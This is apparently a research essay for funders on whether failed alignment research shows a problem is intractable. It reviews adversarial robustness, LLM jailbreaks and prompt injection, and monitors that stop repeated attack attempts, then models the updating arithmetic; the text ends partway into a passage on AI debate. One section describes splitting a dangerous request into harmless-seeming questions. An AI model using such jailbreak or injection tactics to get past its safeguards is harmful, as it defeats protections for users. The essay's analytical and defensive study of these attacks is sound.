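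If the limit is 90%, the rise from 44% to 75% covers about two-thirds of the possible improvement, so the field has done better than it seems. The last third looks likely to take a great deal of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times what their own best network needed. That would occupy 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. They conclude that the field needs more efficient training methods and better designs.

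Wu and colleagues tried another design, the vision transformer, and got slightly further, but most of their gain still came from using a larger network and training it for longer. A smaller version with a fifth of the training reached 71.3%, hardly more than the previous record.

### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to explain why robustness is so hard to achieve. They consider the set of all images that a network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and estimate its number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary without leaving the set. Real photographs of any one class vary in about 10 to 20 ways. For an ordinary network, the set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072.

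A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space. Any picture of a dog is therefore close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and an attacker only has to find that image. The misalignment is "exponential" because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. The network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would, and most of them look like noise.

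If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and a random image should lie further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks of varying robustness. In the most robust networks, the dimension fell to about 250. It was even lower for a few classes, and the images the networks accepted for those classes began to look like recognisable dogs, horses and deer.

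The evidence that high dimension causes fragility is weaker. The 18 networks show a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a simplified geometric model. None of the networks was trained to lower dimension, so it is unknown whether reducing it directly would make a network robust. Earlier explanations also seemed plausible but did not lead to a solution.

Even so, a partial result like this could change a funder's decision, because it gives later researchers a quantity to aim at. How large the progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Going from 3,060 dimensions to 250 removes 92% of the excess over real photographs. But because volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the remaining 240 or so extra dimensions still leave an enormous number of images that the network accepts and a person would reject. Salvatore and colleagues describe even the best networks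 as exponentially misaligned.

### From pictures to language models

Most researchers in the area have now moved on to language models. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones. They warn that another decade of work could produce little. The six areas they cover include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task.

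An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no counterpart to the limit of 8 (out of 255) on changes to each pixel, because a dangerous answer is unacceptable however the prompt is worded. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model.

Adversarial robustness is harder to achieve for text than for images because defenders can't search efficiently for the worst text inputs. Automatic methods reliably found near-worst images, and developers could train against them. Human experts still found worse text inputs than automatic methods did, so developers mostly trained against attacks they already knew about.

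Evaluation is also harder. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which is less reliable than using people. They also have to check that the defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request would pass any safety test. Companies update their models without announcing it, so outsiders often can't repeat a test. Schwinn and colleagues, who independently reached a similar diagnosis, add that automatic attacks on language models usually fail some of the time even when the model has no defence. A defence may therefore score well only because the attacks were weak.

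This last difficulty is the most serious for a funder because it affects the record of progress. Yearly robustness scores for images since 2018 allow a reasonable guess at how fast the field is moving. Language models have no comparable scores, so a lack of measured progress could mean either that there was none or that nobody could measure it.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their conclusion. One is that the new problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They largely accept this, and agree that showing a dangerous weakness in a real system is useful even if nobody can define the harm exactly. But for scientific understanding, they want researchers to work on precise sub-problems, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

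Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassified images. An image classifier has to give the right label in every context, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives. The reply is that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that are harmless on their own. Methods for detecting signs of harmful behaviour inside the model also resemble earlier methods for detecting adversarial images, which failed.

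Some researchers deny that progress has stopped, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true in general, but they distinguish average-case safety (how often a model fails under typical attacks) from worst-case security (whether any attack succeeds). They think average-case safety may be improving while worst-case security has barely changed, and that most models still produce harmful output for a determined attacker. Nearly all the studies they cite are from 2025 or earlier, so the paper is weaker evidence about the latest models than its date suggests.

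### Whether the standard is realistic

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the field holds defences to an unfair standard. A typical paper assumes that the attacker has unlimited access to the model and that the model has no other protection. Reviewers expect a new defence to be nearly perfect under these conditions, even against future attacks, but hold new attacks to a much lower standard.

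Their main example is a published attack on a system that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse knows the inner workings of the detection model, which the hospital's IT department normally handles. Even the weaker version of the attack requires knowledge of about 24,700 record accesses a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140.

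Eykholt and colleagues propose defending the whole system, not just the model. An attacker usually has to probe a model many times before succeeding, and the researchers found that this probing looks very different from normal use. Simple detection could therefore stop many existing attacks before they begin, though perhaps not in every application.

Suppose a model and its filters together stop 99.9% of attacks, and each attack is independent. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%. If a monitor blocks the attacker after 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The monitor makes the system much safer, even though the model is no more secure in the worst case than before.

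Developers of deployed models have taken this route, combining several safeguards and keeping some of the details secret. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that this has clearly helped protect users from harmful content, but they object that outsiders can't test such systems properly, so the gains may be smaller than they appear. Security engineers have a long-standing rule that a system should remain safe even if its design becomes public, and a safeguard that depends on secrecy may fail suddenly once its details are known. The arithmetic has a similar weakness because it assumes independent attempts, but an attacker who finds one method that works can reuse it or share it.

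The strict standard is therefore reasonable when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because a low average failure rate is then much less reassuring. It is excessive when harm builds up gradually, as with abusive messages, where halving the failure rate halves the damage.

### Which problem looks intractable

The record does not show that the CIFAR-10 problem is intractable. The score has risen by 31 points under a fixed test, and people can correctly classify about 90% of the attacked pictures, so this level of robustness is possible for some kind of system. Reaching it by scaling up adversarial training looks hopeless, but that is a judgment about one approach. The estimate of 10^30 operations supports that judgment far better than the long list of broken defences does.

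The prospects for worst-case security in language models are much worse. Researchers have not solved even the restricted version of the problem for small images, after more than a decade and probably many hundreds of researcher-years, and they have no agreed way to measure progress on the unrestricted version. The example of human vision doesn't help here either, since people are often manipulated through language. A funder has good reason to doubt that any known approach will deliver worst-case security within a few years.

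It is less certain that the problem itself is intractable. Many of the failed defences shared the same flaws, and only adversarial training has been tested over a long period and measured properly. Results on images may also not predict results on text well. The record justifies substantially lowering the probability that worst-case security is achievable in time, but it is far from proof that such security is impossible.

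Average-case safety appears tractable, although the public evidence is thinner than it should be for such widely used models. Newer models resist typical attacks better, and layers of safeguards reduce the remaining harm. A funder whose plan needs only a low rate of failure, with monitors to catch repeated attempts, can reasonably keep paying for this work. A plan that fails if a single input gets through depends on solving the worst-case problem, and would be safer with a way to limit the damage when the model's defences fail.

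## How far failure should lower the estimate

Besides the amount of failed effort, the odds calculation requires *s*, the chance that this much effort would have solved the problem if it were tractable. *s* depends on how hard the funder thought the problem was at the start. The earlier calculation for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) assumed a 1% chance of a breakthrough per researcher-year, but other assumptions are at least as reasonable and give very different answers. Depending on the assumption, a funder who started out 70% confident that a problem was solvable might be 44% confident or 0.01% confident after 1,000 researcher-years without success.

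### When nobody knows the difficulty

People solve most research problems only once, so they have no earlier solution from which to estimate the effort required. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In the model, a problem's difficulty is the fixed amount of effort needed to solve it, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is meant for problems like building an economical fusion reactor, where even the order of magnitude of the effort required is unknown, and not for expensive projects whose cost is easy to estimate, like giving every child a laptop.

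Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for this kind of ignorance: there should be no range from *X* to 10*X* that the funder thinks more than 30% likely to contain the true difficulty. The easiest distribution to work with is log-uniform, which gives every doubling of effort between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* the same probability. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then the number of doublings from *x* to *z*, as a share of the doublings from *x* to *y*:

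chance of success by *z* = ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the work has reached *z* without success, the difficulty must lie between *z* and *y*, and the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is:

chance per extra unit = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *z*))

*z* has the largest effect. One more researcher-year is a large part of the next doubling after ten researcher-years of work, but a tiny part after a thousand. The logarithm has the opposite effect, because the upper limit gets closer as *z* grows, but it changes slowly.

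A Pareto distribution is similar but has no upper limit. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used one to model how long AI researchers would take to find a clear path to human-level AI. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success per extra unit of effort is α ÷ *z*, where α is a constant that is smaller for harder problems. Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however many doublings have already failed. The log-uniform formula for the chance per extra unit is the same, except that it has 1 ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *z*) in place of α. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find it easier to guess an upper limit than to guess α.

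### Allowing for impossibility

Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution. One reader of the essay asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked. The reply was that the model gives the chance of success if success is possible, so a funder should multiply the value of the work by the probability that it is. That is fine for a decision made today, but the probability itself has to fall as failures accumulate. If *p* is the original probability that the problem is solvable, and *F* is the chance that a solvable problem would have resisted this much effort, Bayes' rule gives:

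probability of solvable after failure = *p* × *F* ÷ (*p* × *F* + 1 − *p*)

This is the earlier odds formula written as a probability, with *F* = 1 − *s*. It assumes for now that the researchers used sound approaches.

Suppose a problem has a 70% chance of being solvable and, if solvable, would need between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years of work. Ten researcher-years is two people working for five years. Ten thousand is about three times what the whole AI safety field has done since 2010, so a problem that needed more would be effectively impossible for most funders. The range covers three factors of ten, each with about a 23% chance of containing the amount of work needed, so it passes Cotton-Barratt's test.

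After 100 researcher-years without success, the work has covered one of the three factors of ten, so *F* is two-thirds and the probability that the problem is solvable falls from 70% to 61%. After 1,000, *F* is one-third and the probability is 44%.

Meanwhile, the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds rises from 9% to 13%. At the start, each doubling had a 7% chance of containing the solution. Failure rules out the doublings already tried, so the 7% for each later doubling becomes a larger share of the remaining possibilities. But doubling from 100 researcher-years takes another 100, and doubling from 1,000 takes another 1,000, so the chance of success per researcher-year falls about sevenfold, from 0.13% to 0.019%.

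Depending on what a solution is worth, a funder could reasonably stop at that point because progress had become expensive. But the problem would still have nearly an even chance of being solvable, so it would be a mistake to tell other funders that it looked impossible.

The upper limit is a guess, and it affects the results. In this example, the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds reaches 19% after 5,000 researcher-years and drops to zero at 10,000, where the distribution ends. Nobody's real beliefs change so abruptly. If the limit is raised to 100,000, the chance that the problem is solvable after 1,000 researcher-years of failure rises from 44% to 54%, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds falls from 13% to 8%. Differences of that size are therefore a weak basis for a decision unless there is some reason to prefer one limit over another.

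### When the success rate is known

The other simple model gives every researcher-year the same chance of success, λ. It suits work made up of many similar attempts, such as testing one chemical compound after another. The chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after *z* researcher-years is e^(−λ*z*), and the average effort needed is 1 ÷ λ. If the average is 100 researcher-years, λ is 1%, as in the ELK calculation.

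The table compares the two models, starting in both cases from a 70% chance that the problem is solvable.

| Model | Failed researcher-years | Problem is solvable | Next doubling succeeds | Next researcher-year succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10 to 10,000 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 0.13% |
| Log-uniform, 10 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 44% | 13% | 0.019% |
| Constant rate, average 100 | 100 | 46% | 29% | 0.46% |
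| Constant rate, average 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

After 100 researcher-years of failure, the models give fairly similar probabilities that the problem is solvable, but after 1,000 they differ widely. Under the constant-rate model, a solvable problem has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of resisting ten times the average effort, so impossibility is by far the better explanation and the question is practically settled. Under the log-uniform model, the question is still open, because a problem that has resisted 1,000 researcher-years may just be one of the harder solvable ones.

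The choice of model can also matter more than the count of effort. With a constant rate of 1%, a funder who started at even odds ended at 46% using the low count for ELK and 8% using the high count. With a log-uniform range of difficulty from 10 to 10,000, the same funder would end at 48% or 35%. A funder this unsure of the difficulty has less reason to pay for a better count.

### Uncertainty about the rate

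Few funders would know that λ was exactly 1%. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) works out what happens when the rate is constant but unknown. It explains why some things that have lasted a long time, including some unsolved problems, can be expected to last longer still.

Ord's example is a radioactive atom. If its rate of decay is known, its past is irrelevant, because an atom that has survived for a year is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. If the atom's type and rate are unknown, each day that it survives is evidence that the rate is low, so the observer should expect it to last longer even though the atom hasn't changed. Ord shows that if every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the chance of survival eventually falls in proportion to 1 ÷ time. This is a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, so uncertainty about a constant rate gives the same model that applies to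 problems of unknown difficulty.

Suppose the rate in the example could be anything from 0 to 2% per researcher-year, so that its average is still 1%. After 1,000 failed researcher-years, the probability that the problem is solvable is about 10%, a thousand times higher than when the rate was known to be 1%.

Something similar happens when language models attempt a set of problems many times. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across the whole set, however, researchers have seen performance improve much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens only if the set contains enough problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. As the models solve the easier problems, these hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

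Ord notes that the slow decline lasts only if the success rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate must be above some minimum, the exponential decline eventually returns. A funder who wants to treat 1,000 failed researcher-years as almost conclusive therefore has to explain why a solvable problem couldn't have had a much lower success rate than expected. That may be easy for a search through a known list of candidates, but it would be very hard for most theoretical research.

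A funder who can't choose between the models can use both. With half the weight on the log-uniform model and half on the known rate of 1%, the probability that the problem is solvable is 55% after 100 failed researcher-years and 28% after 1,000. The longer failure is evidence against the 1% rate as well as against solvability, because at that rate a solvable problem would almost certainly have been solved by then. The 1% rate therefore has almost no influence on the 28% figure.

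### Choosing a starting point

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson had to choose a prior for another long effort that had not yet succeeded. The report estimated when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson based the estimate on how much time, research effort and computing power had gone into the field without success, and on the record of comparable projects, deliberately ignoring how close researchers seemed to be.

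Sustained failure should reduce confidence most among people who expected the problem to be easy. One of Davidson's calculations starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, then updates on the 64 years without it from 1956 to 2020. If the first year of work had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 21%. It rises to 29% if that first-year chance was 1 in 100, and to 67% if it was 1 in 10.

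Davidson thought the jump to 67% was implausibly large, and took this as a reason to reject 1 in 10 as a starting point. Funders can use the same check. If a prior implies that three years of failure by a small team should nearly rule a problem out, and that seems absurd, the prior was probably too optimistic. The check is only safe before the results come in, because afterwards people who like a research direction can use it as an excuse to revise the prior until the failure no longer counts.

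Davidson set the first year's chance by comparing AGI with several reference classes, or groups of similar cases. The most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson's 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so Davidson used a much lower, conservative estimate of a 25% chance in the first 100 years, or about 1 in 300 for the first year. Mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about 1 in 170 solved each year, but Davidson rated them the least informative class, doubting that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

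They are a better match for some alignment research. The learning-theoretic agenda and the worst-case version of ELK both look for mathematical results, and a few theorists do most of the work. For sparse autoencoders or robust image classifiers, past engineering projects are probably a better guide.

### How long conjectures stay open

The figure of 1 in 170 comes from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal), which used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The share still unsolved halved about every 117 years, and a constant annual rate fitted the data closely. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) had earlier analysed 144 conjectures from the same source, 60 of them solved. It estimated a rate of 1% a year, for an average wait of 100 years. It also tried three other kinds of distribution, but the data were too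 sparse to tell them apart. Steady growth in the number of mathematicians also obscured the underlying pattern.

Hisano and Sornette also used their rate to forecast P versus NP, and gave it a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. That figure comes from applying 1% a year to the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated. But when they wrote, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance of one in the remaining 12. This mistake is easy to make with a constant rate, because past failure doesn't lower the rate but does use up time in which success could have come.

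These figures are per calendar year, but a funder needs a figure based on effort. Hisano and Sornette used world population, which grew by about 2% a year, as a rough guide to the number of mathematicians. At that rate, total effort doubles every 35 years, so a constant chance of success per year is also a constant chance per doubling of effort. A Pareto distribution has this property, with α equal to the annual success rate divided by the growth rate. Hisano and Sornette's success rate implies an α of 0.5, and Bergal's implies 0.3.

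If the effort needed to solve the problem in the example follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 10 researcher-years, the probability that the problem is solvable after 1,000 failed researcher-years is 19% with an α of 0.5, and 37% with an α of 0.3. Both are below the log-uniform figure of 44% but far above 0.01%. If the number of mathematicians grew faster than the general population, α would be smaller and the failure would be even weaker evidence. The record of conjectures therefore supports a fairly small update, at least for theoretical work.

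The data have obvious biases, some of which Bergal lists. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the wait for a solution look too short. They may also remember unusually hard conjectures more often, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

A mathematician can settle a conjecture by proving it false, but a funder who wants a method for detecting deception gains much less from a proof that no such method exists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 in which AI had made a substantive contribution. The papers covered 717 named open problems and fully resolved 510, proving 329 conjectures true and 181 false. If a similar share of alignment problems has a negative answer, roughly a third of the solutions in the base rate would be failures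 for the funder.

The same study shows how quickly a rate per calendar year can become outdated. The share of mathematics papers with a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14% in August. AI is clearly adding a great deal of effort that a count of mathematicians leaves out, although the 510 resolved problems don't give a success rate, since people are more likely to write papers about problems they have solved. A rate estimated from the past two centuries is probably too low for the next few years, but it still helps a funder interpret past failures, because human researchers did that work.

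### The hundredfold range

Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that the range of possible tractability is narrower than it seems, which would ease some people's worry that these choices let a funder rate a problem as almost any degree of intractable. Kwa measures tractability per doubling of the effort on a problem, not per extra researcher-year, and takes a 10% chance of success per doubling as typical.

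A problem ten times less tractable than typical would have about a 1% chance of being solved per doubling of effort. Reaching a 10% chance of a solution would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the present effort. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. A problem ten times more tractable than typical would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy are rare because somebody has usually solved them already. So most problems worth considering should lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

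The logarithm in the log-uniform formula keeps the range narrow. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt breaks tractability into three factors: the chance that the problem is soluble, an adjustment for whether a solution is plausible at the current level of effort, and 1 ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *z*). If one person thinks the upper limit is a million times the present effort and another thinks it is ten times, their values for the third factor differ by only a factor of six. The other two factors aren't limited by a logarithm, so tractability can be close to zero if a problem is probably impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, or clearly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars.

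Kwa makes the same exceptions. One exception is a problem that nobody knows how to attack. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, recalled that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for that reason, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Another exception is any problem whose returns are not logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, takes about the same effort for each load.

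One of Kwa's examples of a very hard problem within the range was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the pattern of the prime numbers. Kwa guessed that a thousand times the resources would give far better than a 10% chance of solving it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. This result fits Kwa's guess but doesn't test it well, since nobody knows how many human researcher-years the AI's work was equivalent to. It does show that excellent researchers can fail to solve a solvable problem for more than 160 years.

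Kwa's argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that one live research direction is a thousand times less tractable than another, unless they can point to one of the exceptions. But a direction's own record of failure can still justify a very low estimate. In the constant-rate example, the chance that the next doubling succeeds after 1,000 failed researcher-years is about a thousandth of Kwa's typical 10%, entirely because the problem now looks impossible. The argument is also little help in estimating the value of one more researcher. If two directions have the same chance of success per doubling but one has had ten times as much past effort, a researcher-year spent on that one adds about a tenth as much to its chance of success.

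### Partial success

The most obvious objection to all these models is that research is rarely all or nothing. The best robust accuracy on small images rose from 44% to 75% in seven years, and a model that included only whether the problem was solved would leave out this progress.

Cotton-Barratt extends the model to fields made up of many separate problems. In one simulation, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among those still unsolved. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Later results take more effort than early ones, but there is no long period without results.

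If a research direction consists of many problems of varied difficulty, complete failure should lower the estimate more than the single-problem model implies, because some of the easy problems should have been solved by now. A steady flow of small results is more encouraging, but only about problems of the same kind. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, in which case solving the other parts brings a full solution hardly any closer.

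A direction may also need several separate advances before it produces anything useful. In Davidson's model of this case, the chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. Early failure should therefore barely lower a funder's estimate. The lower limit in the log-uniform model has a similar but cruder effect. In the example, the first 10 researcher-years of failure leave the probability at exactly 70%.

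### Knowing more than the model

These distributions describe what to believe when almost nothing is known about a problem, and anyone who knows more should use that knowledge. One commenter on Kwa's essay gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so in a logarithmic model, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have been as likely to solve the problem as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion. But $2 million could not have solved the problem, because it would not pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people.

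Knowing how much work a project or method requires can put limits on the distribution. If a project includes 1,000 researcher-years of routine work, the difficulty can't be below 1,000, and failure before then shouldn't lower the estimate. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000, the distribution should have a lot of probability there, and the uncertainty is whether a faster method exists. The image-classifier problem is roughly like the second case. Existing methods would need an estimated 10^30 operations to match human performance, so the useful question is how likely researchers are to find something much more efficient.

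A team's own sense of how close it is to a breakthrough is harder to weigh. Davidson left such judgments out, while accepting that some people consider them the most important evidence. They probably deserve weight in proportion to how well an outsider can check them. A list of the remaining steps, with an estimate for each and a record of how earlier estimates turned out, could reasonably replace an ignorance prior, but a feeling that the breakthrough is near should barely change that prior.

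Commenters on Kwa's essay discussed when to give up the ignorance prior, using the example of a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. One commenter thought the next 100 hours must have more than a 1% chance of success, because the student might find a trick. Another thought that less than 1% was reasonable if the student had already tried every technique they knew and could not learn any more. A later reply suggested that the answer depends partly on whether the student can learn new material. A funder can similarly ask a research team that has been stuck for years which ideas it has not yet tried, and whether it has recently learned anything that would give it new ones.

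## Telling a failed approach from an intractable problem

The calculations so far assumed that researchers were using approaches that could work, but researchers often don't know whether theirs can. Wu's model of this situation implies that the number of different approaches tried can matter more than the total effort.

### Updating on two approaches

In the model, a solver is looking for a single breakthrough. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard, but the solver knows neither. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy, while work on a flawed approach never succeeds. The solver can think up a new approach at any time, but doing so takes resources.

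Suppose for a moment that the solver does know λ, and gives an approach a probability ν₀ of being valid before starting. After an amount of effort *K* without success, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the approach is valid = ν₀e^(−λ*K*) ÷ (ν₀e^(−λ*K*) + 1 − ν₀)

The term e^(−λ*K*) is the chance that a valid approach would have produced nothing yet. If ν₀ is 0.5 and λ is 1, one unit of failed effort lowers the probability that the approach is valid from 50% to 27%. If λ is 2, the same failure lowers it to 12%, because a valid approach would be more likely to have succeeded by then.

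Now suppose the solver thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard (λ = 1) or easy (λ = 2), and spends one unit of effort on one approach and then one unit on another.

| | At the start | After the first approach fails | After the second also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem is hard | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| First approach is valid | 50% | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Another unit on the first approach would succeed | 37.4% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
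| A unit on an untried approach would succeed | 37.4% | 36.9% | 36.3% |

The second approach's failure made the first approach slightly more likely to be valid, even though nobody worked on the first during that time. The second failure made it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem, one unit of effort without success is weaker evidence against an approach.

The change is small. An untried approach is still more than twice as likely as a failed one to succeed with the next unit of effort. The second failure is therefore a reason to return to a failed approach only if new ones are scarce or hard to develop, as they probably are in theoretical alignment research.

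### Going back, and giving up

When the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to spend the same effort on each approach and never return to one after dropping it. When the solver doesn't know the difficulty, Wu proves that the best plan includes returning to abandoned approaches and spending more effort on every approach as failures accumulate.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and a new one costs a tenth of what a solution is worth. The solver spends 1.06 units on the first approach and 1.06 on the second, then divides another 0.13 between the two before looking for a third. The example is a good argument for keeping records that would let someone resume an abandoned approach, but a weak one for reviving everything a field has dropped, because the solver returns to earlier approaches only very briefly.

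If "hard" means difficult but still solvable, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches, even if a problem known to be hard would not have been worth starting. If it means impossible, only a finite number of approaches are worth trying.

Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable and, if it is, each approach independently has a 50% chance of being valid. Researchers work on each approach until a valid one would almost certainly have succeeded. The first approach has a 25% chance of solving the problem. As each one fails, the chance for the next falls to 17%, 10%, 6% and then 3%. If trying an approach takes resources worth 5% of the value of a solution, the fourth is just worth trying and the fifth is not.

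In Wu's model, finding new approaches costs the solver something but working on existing ones is free, so the solver keeps working on old approaches even after they stop looking for new ones. A funder who pays salaries would have to stop sooner.

### Why long effort on one approach proves little

A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so its failure is not evidence of how hard the problem is. A solver could therefore fail forever with one approach and still want to try a new one.

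Suppose the solver in the example with rates of 1 and 2 stays with the first approach. The probability that the problem is hard rises to about 55% after 0.9 units of effort, then falls. After five units it is back to 50.2%, while the probability that the approach is valid has dropped to 0.3%. The solver has learned that the approach is flawed, but very little about whether the problem is hard.

If a problem is either solvable or impossible, the failure of one approach is evidence that it's impossible, but only up to a limit. However long the work continues, failure can't lower the odds that the problem is solvable below the starting odds multiplied by the chance that the approach was flawed.

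This greatly changes the result of the earlier constant-rate example, in which 1,000 failed researcher-years lowered the probability that a problem was solvable from 70% to 0.01%. That figure holds only if all the effort went into approaches that could work. Suppose instead that, if the problem is solvable, each approach has an independent 50% chance of being valid, and a valid one has a 1% chance of success per researcher-year.

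| How researchers spent the 1,000 researcher-years | Probability that the problem is solvable |
|---|---|
| All on one approach | 54% |
| 500 on each of two approaches | 37% |
| 100 on each of ten approaches | 5% |
| 20 on each of 50 approaches | 2% |

A funder who knows only the total effort could therefore be badly wrong about the problem. Wu also gives a reason to expect effort to be concentrated on a few approaches. In a version of the model with an investor and an entrepreneur, the entrepreneur bears the cost of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward, and so tries too few and spends too long on each. If research teams are in a similar position, a long record of failure will usually cover fewer approaches than the funder would have liked.

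### Where the model is too simple

Wu assumes that approaches are valid or flawed independently of each other, but real approaches often share a method or an assumption, as the many variants of the sparse autoencoder do. In the main version of the model, every approach is also equally promising, whereas researchers usually try their best ideas first. Wu notes that this gives them another reason to return to old approaches, even when they know how hard the problem is, because the untried ones look worse.

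The difficulty of the problem is also fixed in the model. In alignment it changes as AI models improve, so a failure from 2020 may be weak evidence about what is possible in 2026.

The most important omission is that the solver never learns why an approach failed. Researchers often do, and a funder can learn much more from the reason than from the failure alone. It therefore helps to ask whether the failed approaches were independent, whether they met the same obstacle, whether anyone has proved that the obstacle can't be avoided, and whether that proof covers the problem that matters.

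### Independence, obstacles and proofs

To check whether failed approaches are independent, a funder can list what each approach needs to be true and look for assumptions that appear on every list. Suppose a funder is 70% confident that a problem is solvable, and each of ten approaches has a 25% chance of working if it is. If the approaches are independent and all ten fail thorough trials, the funder's confidence should fall to 12%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each approach still has a 25% chance overall, but after ten failures the funder should be 54% confident, because the most likely explanation is that the shared assumption is false.

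Variety therefore makes failure more informative and success more likely. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, from the alignment company Conjecture, defends variety on other grounds, arguing that research advances through ideas that fail in useful ways and that any one way of looking at a problem eventually stops yielding new evidence. One commenter agreed but worried that researchers who pursued variety for its own sake would abandon principled thinking too early. That worry seems right, and approaches that nobody seriously expected to work add very little evidence when they fail.

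If independent approaches all fail at the same point, the obstacle probably belongs to the problem. A shared assumption is a more likely cause when the approaches have one, and someone should then try an approach without it. The defences against adversarial images that Carlini's team broke failed for familiar reasons, but adversarial training kept improving, so the obstacle can't have been common to every approach. The counterexamples to proposed solutions for ELK also raise the question of whether the obstacle lies in the problem or in an assumption the proposals share.

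A proof of impossibility is much stronger evidence than any number of failures. Another commenter on Conjecture's essay gave three examples. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can settle every arithmetical question. Abel and Ruffini showed that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The CAP theorem shows that a database spread over several machines can't guarantee both consistent data and constant availability when connections between the machines fail. The commenter wanted at least a few people to look for such proofs in alignment, since researchers who assume their problems are solvable may never find out otherwise. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody had such a proof against the approaches discussed in the essay.

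Even a correct impossibility proof may not apply to the problem people need to solve. Engineers solve fifth-degree equations numerically, to whatever accuracy they need, because the theorem rules out only a certain kind of formula. Database designers decide which guarantee to relax when a connection fails. A funder who hears that a problem is provably impossible should ask which of the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

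### Obfuscated arguments in debate

Debate between AI systems illustrates these questions in alignment. It is meant to help a human judge supervise AI on questions too complex for the judge to answer alone. One debater supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The opponent chooses a claim to challenge, the first debater breaks that claim down further, and this repeats until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge never has to read the whole argument, but an honest debater can defeat a dishonest argument only by finding its flaw.

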